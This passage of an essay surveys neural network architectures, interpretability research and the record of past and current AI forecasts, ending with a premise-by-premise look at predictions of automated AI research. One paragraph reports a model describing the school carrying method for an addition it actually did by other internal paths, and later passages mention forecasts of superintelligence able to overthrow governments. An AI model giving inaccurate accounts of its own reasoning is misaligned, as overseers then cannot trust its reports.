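The Chinese company Moonshot reported a similar result in 2025. It trained two models with 48 billion parameters each on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used full attention in every layer, and the other replaced it with a running summary in three of every four layers. The second model did better on most tests and could generate text up to six times as fast on very long contexts.

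Researchers have even revived the long short-term memory network. In 2025 Maximilian Beck, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues compared a redesigned version with transformers, at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The redesigned network had a lower prediction error for the same amount of computation. The researchers were testing their own design, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

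Nvidia has since used a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers in a much larger model, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. It is about as accurate as other large open models and generates text up to six times as fast. This isn't a comparison at equal compute, because the models also differ in size and training data, but it shows that a hybrid can work at this scale.

Architecture matters, since the older memory networks fell further behind transformers as training runs grew. But several good designs now perform similarly. They all let information pass easily through many layers, train efficiently on parallel chips and can retrieve details from earlier in the text. The requirements for a general learner therefore seem fairly loose, as one would expect if most of the ability comes from the learning rule, the data and the size of the network.

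### What training builds

A short program can still produce a complicated mind. Researchers often study a trained model by training a second network to describe the model's activity as a combination of "features", patterns that each respond to roughly one thing. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

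Some of the mechanisms are very general. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described "induction heads", parts of the attention layers that continue a repeated pattern. If a text mentions Levent Alpöge and the word "Levent" appears again later, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and makes "Alpöge" more likely. This works even for sequences of random tokens, so the model doesn't need to have seen the name in training. Nobody programmed the mechanism, and it appears fairly suddenly, early in training.

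Models also reuse mechanisms for different tasks. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2023) compared how GPT-2 worked out who received an object and what color an object was, and found that about 78% of the attention heads involved were the same. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used largely the same features for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, and separate features to produce the answer in the right language.

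Arithmetic looks more like Minsky's collection of tricks. When the same model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that other language models also do arithmetic with many small rules of thumb, such as neurons that respond when the answer falls within a certain range. But a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained only to add numbers as if on a 113-hour clock learned a single method based on rotations around a circle. A general learning rule can evidently produce either kind of solution.

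Minsky's picture therefore fits the trained model better than it fits the program that trained it. But his agents had distinct jobs, and the parts of a network overlap much more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts in each of its 61 layers, 23,424 in all, and uses six per layer for each token. When the French company Mistral studied an earlier model of this type in 2024, it found no obvious division of experts by topic, such as law or chemistry, despite what the name suggests. The choice of expert seemed to depend more on grammar and the form of the text.

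Researchers can explain only a small part of what these models do, so they don't yet know the balance between general and special mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those explanations covered only part of the process. General mechanisms are also easier to find because they show up in many prompts, while a special one may operate only on a rare subject. So a trained model may well contain far more of Minsky's tricks than anyone has listed.

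## How past AI forecasts have been scored

1a3orn and Christiano read the same debate but gave some of the forecasts opposite marks. One doubtful mark matters less in a collection of a hundred forecasts, but the result then depends on who collected them and what they missed.

### Ninety-five dates

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of when people had expected human-level AI. Two researchers at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the online literature and found 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a timeline, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each timeline to a single year.

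According to the summary in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), the predicted dates, excluding those after 2100, had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. There was no evidence that forecasters predict AI just in time to save themselves from death, which is roughly the bias that Schmidhuber suspected in himself.

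The study also reported that experts' predicted dates looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts traced that mistaken finding to an error in handling the spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error doesn't affect the wide spread of dates. Because the dates vary so much, most of the forecasters must be wrong, though a few may have had real insight.

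Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found another problem with the collection that the institute's contractors had assembled. Of the 65 individual forecasts he examined from it, 46 came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a site with roots in the same group of futurists. People who moved among machine learning researchers might have collected quite different dates.

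The collection had only three forecasts from the two decades after 1971, two by Moravec and one by Waltz, all based on the brain's computing power. They amount to little more than one piece of evidence, because all three would be wrong if software did not soon follow hardware.

### Hype that grew in the retelling

Muehlhauser also looked up the original texts of famous early predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of any work a person can do. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, although he is often quoted that way, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This context softens the forecast, but the technical claim was still wrong by decades.

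Another often-quoted forecast comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Marvin Minsky supposedly predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". The reporter also misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. It is better to score Minsky on what he published himself. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which turned out to be wrong.

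Other computer scientists were more cautious. In a rarely quoted 1972 survey, 67 British and American researchers in or near the field estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The largest group therefore put it after 2022, which now looks right.

### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous cases in detail. The first was the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, whose authors included McCarthy, Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They planned to work out how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems in one summer. They were as well qualified as anyone, and their plan divided the problem up sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues thought the forecast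 would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time, but judged it very wrong.

In the second case, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy in 1965. He predicted that its optimism would fade because early successes kept leading to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. He pointed to the ambiguity of language and the importance of context. Armstrong and colleagues called his predictions astoundingly prescient, and Muehlhauser found them largely correct.

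Both verdicts depend on a charitable reading. As Muehlhauser noted, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Language models run on digital computers and handle ambiguous sentences well, so a literal reader in 2026 would mark some of his claims wrong. The verdict on Dartmouth is also partly out of date. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that machines still had not mastered any of the tasks in the proposal. That is no longer true of language, though the proposal's timetable was still wrong.

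The remaining cases were Kurzweil's forecasts, John Searle's argument that a program could manipulate symbols without understanding them, and Steve Omohundro's claim that advanced AIs would tend to develop drives such as self-protection. Searle's argument contains almost no forecasts, and Omohundro's claim held up better as a warning than as a statement of what must happen.

Research on other professions suggests why expertise helped so little at Dartmouth. Experts tend to do well when they repeat a task often and quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who forecasts the arrival of AI can do neither. Armstrong and colleagues put more trust in explicit models, but they noted that a forecaster who extrapolates computing power still relies on judgment about how much of it AI needs. They also distinguished "grind", which managers can schedule fairly well, from "insight", such as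 proving the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody can schedule.

### Kurzweil at 86% and at 7%

Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. The figure comes from a count of 147 predictions, of which 115 were supposedly correct and another 12 "essentially correct", or off by a year or two:

(115 + 12) / 147 = 86%

Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, checked a Wikipedia list of Ray Kurzweil's predictions that one article had cited as evidence of his accuracy, and found that 7% were accurate. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess the predictions in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They found his record surprisingly good, but his own assessment of it very inaccurate.

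The scorers did not all use the same list of predictions, but much of the gap between their scores probably comes from how generously they read the predictions. Luu's main complaint is that Kurzweil rounds up. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual rate was then about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil later postponed the date by more than a year for each year that passed.

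The percentages also don't account for how hard the predictions were. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got only 50%, but his claims about technology were much bolder, and Luu judged his general picture of the future quite accurate.

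Luu concluded that good forecasters know a field deeply and learn from their errors, while bad ones apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. This is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weak. Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia, found that all of them had poor records, and then picked the better forecasters from memory. Luu acknowledges that this could bias the result.

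### A hundred guesses

Memory is a poor way to choose forecasters because people remember the ones who were right. Suppose a hundred people who know nothing about AI each guess a different year from 2001 to 2100 for when it will reach human level. If the true date is 2028, five of them will have been within two years of it. Those five can all give reasons for their guesses, and interviewers will ignore the other 95.

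Now suppose that ten of the hundred do have some insight, which gives each of them a 50% chance of coming within two years. The other ninety still have a 5% chance. On average, the number of good forecasts is

with insight: 10 × 0.5 = 5

by luck: 90 × 0.05 = 4.5

An accurate date therefore raises the probability that a forecaster had insight from 10% to 53%, which is still close to even. Equal success on a second, unrelated question with the same odds would raise it to 92%, but few people who have predicted when AI will arrive have made a second forecast of that kind.

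Moravec's and Legg's dates get attention today partly because they still look good. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people can unknowingly remember their wrong predictions as right. Legg's case is stronger than most because he published his date and kept to it for many years, which rules out that error. But his written record can't show how many other people published dates with equal confidence and are now forgotten.

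Nor does a good date vindicate the argument behind it. Kurzweil's 2029 may turn out well although its premises failed.

### Tournaments

A tournament avoids much of this problem because everyone answers the same questions in advance and the organizers keep a record of all the answers. In 2022, 169 people took part in one that covered AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, mostly on geopolitics. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI achieved.

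| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four errors are not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models would have made all of them. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

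Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. People who did well on the short-run questions did not have distinctive views on the long-run risks, so their scores can't be used to decide whose long-run forecast to trust.

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in a 2021 contest expected the best model to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%.

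Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, while others have been too low or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against a result of 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

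Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies expected progress slightly too early, as what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. The Navier–Stokes solution came 28 years before that. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

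Some forecasters who expected nothing to happen by 2027 will probably receive top scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland considers whether AI will help solve a Millennium Prize problem. He gave 2% for 2027 because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before recognizing a solution. For 2030 he gave 40%, about twice the panel's median. The 2% was sound given that rule, but it gives almost no information about when AI would find a proof.

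### The skeptics' scorecards

Gary Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct (*Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*). That score covers only the predictions he put on the list. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Marcus dismissed a forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "pure fantasy", though it anticipated the recent progress in mathematics.

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. After eight years, he wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that they had "held up pretty well" and had been a little too optimistic overall.

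He has a strong case on cars and robots, and his record on robots is far better than Moravec's. He said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028, and in 2025 the leading company, Waymo, served five. He also said that no robot would be able to help elderly people wash and get out of bed before 2028, and nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks.

Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than", which makes them easier to get right. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. Brooks now considers his date of 2036 for a colony on Mars wildly optimistic, but still expects to mark it as "not wrong" (Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

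Definitions matter here as well. Brooks predicted no driverless taxis with free choice of pickup and destination before 2032. Waymo's passengers already have that choice, but Brooks doesn't count the service as driverless because remote staff can step in when a car is stuck. He had stated this condition by 2019, so he did not invent it to save the prediction, though a less strict judge would mark him wrong. (Copying errors creep in even here. His 2021 scorecard gives 2022 as the earliest year for a more limited taxi service, and the 2026 version gives 2021.)

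Brooks's best-known success in AI is also his most doubtful. In 2018 he predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published the key paper. He counts language models as fulfilling the prediction, since they became famous in 2023 and the transformer paper dates from 2017. But language models are a form of deep learning, so the prediction as worded in 2018 has not come true. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had not foreseen that it would be language models. In January 2021 he had classed GPT-3 among the "overhyped stupidities" (Brooks, 2021, *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*).

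## Current forecasts that rest on the same arguments

Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 can study machines that already do much of what people do, which Moravec and Minsky could not, but their arguments have changed less than their evidence. Some extend a trend, as Moravec did, and others wait for one great discovery, as McCarthy did. Many critics of language models still think that learning from text leaves out something essential. A newer group expects AI to do the remaining research itself, an old idea of Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's that now has much better evidence.

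### Extending a line

Moravec extrapolated computing power and had to assume that ability would follow. A forecaster can now extrapolate a measure of ability instead, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index links old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both.

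The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, along with a number a for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a is 0.1. A model at 150 should score 27%, one at 160 should score 50% and one at 174 should score 80%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 190, the same three models should score about 2%, 5% and 17%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results. The calculation doesn't use a model's date or training compute, so the steady rise that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports comes from the scores, not from an assumption about progress.

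*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI's abilities, reports that the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That score is 24 points above GPT-5's, compared with the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and is higher than the earlier trend predicted. They add that it is "just one data point".

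The caution is sensible, because scores change by a few points as results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* first put Astra at 166, three points below the later figure. It also gives separate scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a gap that the overall score doesn't show.

Trend extrapolation has a fairly good record over a year or two. In the 2022 tournament, neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The record is worse over longer periods, because slopes change. Kurzweil assumed that computing power per dollar would keep doubling every year, but its growth slowed. The capability index's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, so a forecaster who had extended the trend a few months earlier would have expected only about half of the later rise.

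Extrapolating a trend in ability avoids Moravec's doubtful inference from hardware to intelligence, but it requires another inference, from benchmark scores to performance at work. No score on the index marks general intelligence, and a ten-point gain at the top may not make the same practical difference as one lower down. Epoch AI tested this inference on its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models tried 11 realistic tasks in October, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and could not yet replace the staff. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. So forecasters can predict with some confidence roughly where the index will be next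 year, but they should be much less confident about what a model with that score will be able to do in an office.

### A core that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brainlike AI, argued in 2025 that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. He cites the cortex as proof that such a core exists, and regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and nobody knows how they work. He also uses the genome argument, that one brain design, described by a small genome that changed little after the split from chimpanzees, enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

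Byrnes expects someone to find this algorithm, probably in 5 to 25 years. He guesses that training a mind from scratch will take about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10²² operations. That is about a third of what a brain would do in twenty years by Moravec's estimate. One good gaming graphics card might be enough. He expects that getting from the first version that does anything impressive to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years.

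Byrnes bases the short interval on the difference between imitation and discovery. He thinks language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, and that they will have trouble going far beyond what people know. A brainlike learner would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. It would look useless for a long time, but an algorithm that could reach human level unaided could keep improving with little further work. He points to deaf children in Nicaragua who created a new sign language with its own grammar when they had none to copy.

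Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that developers would build a weaker version first and combine it with language models, so the new method would join the existing trend instead of appearing suddenly. He also denied that a simple core implies a short search. He estimated that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet turning that core into systems that work this well took many years. AlphaZero also gives Byrnes's argument little support, since Greenblatt calculated that going from a skilled human level at Go to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing. That increase is a small obstacle if a training run fits on one graphics card, but a large one if the first version is, as Greenblatt expects, perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain.

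Another commenter drew a different lesson from evolution, that engineers who copy the brain's algorithm part by part should see gradual gains. Natural selection keeps only changes that help at once, so each part must have been useful before the next one arrived. Byrnes answered that an incomplete copy might well do something, but that language models could already do it better. A third person supported him with the example of a steam engine. Inventors improved it step by step, but a copy of a finished engine, built piece by piece, may not run until the last piece is in place.

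The record gives Byrnes some support on simplicity and very little on speed. One general method replaced many special ones, as Hawkins and Ng expected. But Hawkins also based his forecast on the cortex and was just as confident, and twenty years of work produced no leading general-purpose model. The genome argument fits a collection of instincts as well as it fits a general learner, and only organizations that could afford enormous training runs got the full benefit of the transformer. One important difference from Hawkins's situation is that a small laboratory can now afford as much computing as a human brain does in childhood, by Moravec's estimate, so if Byrnes is right about the hardware, thousands of groups could test a good idea.

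He used the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that a simple solution can stay hidden even when the reward for finding it is large. He also expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines. Seventeen months later, Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude. The proof weakens the claim that models trained on human text will stay close to existing human knowledge. It doesn't affect his main test, which is whether a language model can found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

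John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, said in a 2022 interview that the code for general intelligence would probably be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code", and he thought one person could write it. The forecast is less radical than it sounds, because Karpathy's nanochat already covers the whole process of making a small chatbot in about 8,000 lines. If a descendant of today's models reaches general intelligence, Carmack could be right about the length even if no one finds a simple principle behind intelligence.

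François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, has emphasized efficiency more than the length of the algorithm. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In 2024 he complained that OpenAI had delayed general intelligence by five to ten years because excitement about language models drew researchers away from other ideas. His research company, Ndea, is trying to combine deep learning with a search for short programs. His tests have been a fair way to judge the disagreement, and the results have counted against the pessimists sooner than most people expected. Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was nearly perfect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole field went in the wrong direction.

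### Something missing

Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks read bank checks in the 1990s, said in 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. Late that year he left Meta to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. He wants machines to learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, by predicting a summary of what comes next instead of every detail. The network that picked out physically impossible clips came from this line of research.

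LeCun's proposal may turn out well, but his earlier argument for it was wrong. In January 2022 he argued that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because everyone knows this and so nobody writes it down. By the following year, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. Lenat had made the same mistake about pronouns in 1995.

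Ilya Sutskever is harder to dismiss as a longtime skeptic of scale, because he helped build AlexNet and was chief scientist at OpenAI when it developed its first GPT models. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He said current models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He predicted that a system that learns as well as a person does would arrive in 5 to 20 years, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, is trying to build one.

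His complaint is about sample efficiency. The objection that people learn from far less experience than networks do has mostly held up, unlike the objection that a network can never learn a particular thing, such as the past tense, pronouns or tables. It doesn't follow that inefficient learning will stop progress, since developers have repeatedly made up for it with more data or with problems that a program can check. Sutton's doubts about language models also belong with the objections about efficiency.

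These forecasts are also hard to score because developers keep adding to the basic recipe. Reinforcement learning was one of the largest additions. If the next is a method for learning on the job, LeCun and Sutskever could say that something was missing, and their opponents could say that it was a modest extension of what already worked.

### Machines that do the research

Patel, too, thought language models lacked fundamental abilities, above all the ability to improve with practice as an employee does. In June 2025 he wrote on his Dwarkesh Podcast site that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get them to do simple jobs for him, such as tidying transcripts, and that the experience had made him expect general intelligence later than he had before.

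By November 2026, Patel had changed his mind about the date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had seen models go from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He concedes that they mostly solve well-defined problems and seldom ask deep new questions. Questions and concepts matter most in mathematics, but an AI company mainly needs to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. He therefore thinks trying a thousand plausible changes would be a very good way to improve a model, even though it would be a poor way to do mathematics.

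In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel repeats his earlier criticism that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could simply take over all office work. But he thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate, and that the automated researchers will then develop the missing abilities.

Others have reached similar conclusions. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he believes AI research will soon run from end to end without people, which he called a "reluctant view". In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the testing organization METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

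Patel's best evidence of a present effect also comes from METR. After three months inside Anthropic, METR's researchers concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the increase. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist questioned this explanation in a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running notes. OpenAI's scores on the capability index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's scores show one similar change, in late 2025. If AI assistance were a separate cause, the leading models should have sped up twice and now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning training a year later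 than OpenAI.

This is a good objection to the index, but METR had access to internal evidence that outsiders lack. Nobody has yet cleanly separated the two causes.

Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that builds training tasks for AI, expects a slower transition. In a 2025 episode of Patel's podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. They argued that farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed along with the increase in horsepower, and that very capable AI would likewise be one change among many. On November 27, 2026, Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast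 for full automation is 2040.

Erdil's position is close to Hanson's in 2008, but Hanson expected the many necessary insights to come from a large human community. If companies can run hundreds of thousands of AI systems that are capable researchers, those systems can do much of that community's work, and the need for many insights is a weaker reason to expect slow progress than it used to be.

### Patel's forecast, premise by premise

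Patel's forecast is a good one to examine in full because he states his reasons clearly. It needs four premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. AI already speeds up AI research substantially.
2. By the end of 2028, AI will equal the best human AI researchers.
3. Automated research will then compress many years of progress into about one.
4. The resulting systems will equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

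The record offers little evidence on the first premise, which people can investigate directly. Lenat guessed at his own share of Eurisko's first Traveller victory, which is a small reason for caution when dividing credit between a program and its user.

The historical record better supports the second view. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics. Lenat and Feigenbaum doubted almost everything else about general learners, but they already made an exception for tasks with a fixed goal. Results in AI research are harder to judge than results in chess, because a promising result on a small model may disappear in a large one, but AI research does produce numbers that a program can compare.

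The third premise has the weakest track record. Solomonoff's prediction of an "infinity point" in 2036 and Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden takeoff both depended on something like it, and later evidence on chip research and large training runs gives it little support. An automated researcher still has to wait for large training runs to finish. Whitfill and Wu's data didn't settle whether extra research effort can replace computing power, so the premise is doubtful but not refuted.

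The fourth forecast repeats Moravec's assumption that machines will gain most abilities at about the same time. The robots he predicted fell decades behind the conversational machines. Similarly, language models have helped settle famous conjectures but have failed to run a small shop at a profit.

One way to apply this record is to adjust the odds of the premises, meaning the chance that a premise is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose the history multiplies the odds of the second premise by 1.5, the third by 0.5 and the fourth by two thirds. These factors are judgments, and a reasonable person could choose others. The table shows the results for two imaginary readers, one cautious about Patel's argument and one confident in it.

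| Premise | Odds multiplied by | Cautious reader | Confident reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI speeds up research now | 1 | 90% → 90% | 95% → 95% |
| 2. Equal to the best researchers by 2028 | 1.5 | 60% → 69% | 90% → 93% |
| 3. Many years of progress in one | 0.5 | 50% → 33% | 80% → 67% |
| 4. Best in every field by 2030 | 0.67 | 60% → 50% | 85% → 79% |
| All four | | 16% → 10% | 58% → 47% |

Both readers become less confident, by 6 and 11 percentage points. But they started about 40 points apart and end more than 35 apart, so their reading of current evidence matters far more than what happened before 2010. The record is more useful for showing them that they should argue less about whether models can learn to do research and more about whether research can advance faster than the supply of computing power grows.

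The bottom row also leaves out some of the probability that Patel's date is right, because ordinary progress might produce the same systems by 2030 even if research never accelerates much.

### Methods, dates and consequences

Being right about neural networks is not enough reason to trust someone's forecasts about their effects, which depend on more than whether backpropagation works. Geoffrey Hinton was right about neural networks for decades, when most of the field was not. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously read scans better within five years. The programs did get good at many of these tasks, but American hospitals offered a record number of training places for radiologists in 2025. Radiologists do more than read scans, the programs worked less well on unfamiliar equipment, and regulators, insurers and courts influenced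 who could sign a report.

Predicting a date requires another kind of knowledge, much of it about prices and investors. Moravec understood copying and training quite well but could not see why anyone would spend twenty million dollars on one artificial mind.

Safety depends on what a trained system tries to do, and the training code doesn't determine that. Yudkowsky doubted the method that worked, yet his warning that developers would not know how their systems would behave has held up well. It is just as possible to be right about the method and wrong about how the systems will behave. In the 2011 interview in which Legg put his median date at 2028, he was asked how likely human extinction would be within about a year of human-level AI, and answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He evidently did not think his knowledge of the field was enough to answer the question with confidence.

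Paul Christiano's work helped turn language models into usable assistants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. His technical record is a good reason to study this scenario, but it is much weaker evidence that the probability is 33% rather than 5% or 60%.

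Forecasts of social effects face a further difficulty, because people's reactions to those effects change the outcome. The political scientist Henry Farrell makes this point about world politics in *International relations has a problem with the future* (2026). He thinks testing rival futures against one another is hopeless early in a transition, when feedback can push events in very different directions. AI forecasts face the same problem as soon as governments and companies begin to act on them.

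### Should the past move anyone?

A skeptic can object that this track record gives too much weight to a handful of stories. Historians of AI remember perhaps a dozen arguments about general intelligence from before 2010, because the people became famous or the forecasts came true. The success of language models alone also determines the scores for Lenat, Papert, Waltz and half of Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky, so those four cases are closer to one result than to four.

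The arithmetic supports this objection. If one kind of argument succeeded in three of four past cases, and every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of its success rate is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%. But there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 34% and 92%, so this kind of argument could usually fail or almost never fail. The calculation also assumes that the four cases were independent and picked at random, and neither assumption holds here.

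The old cases also don't closely resemble the present one. Nobody could test a claim about large networks in 1988, but a claim about automated research in 2026 concerns systems that are already running. One careful experiment on those systems could be better evidence than all the forecasts from the 1980s.

The count of successes and failures therefore shouldn't change anyone's view much. The details are more useful because they show specific steps that went wrong for reasons that can recur, such as treating the resources needed to run a mind as the resources needed to create one. Forecasts for 2027 will add more cases. Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game sold on Steam, the largest store for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
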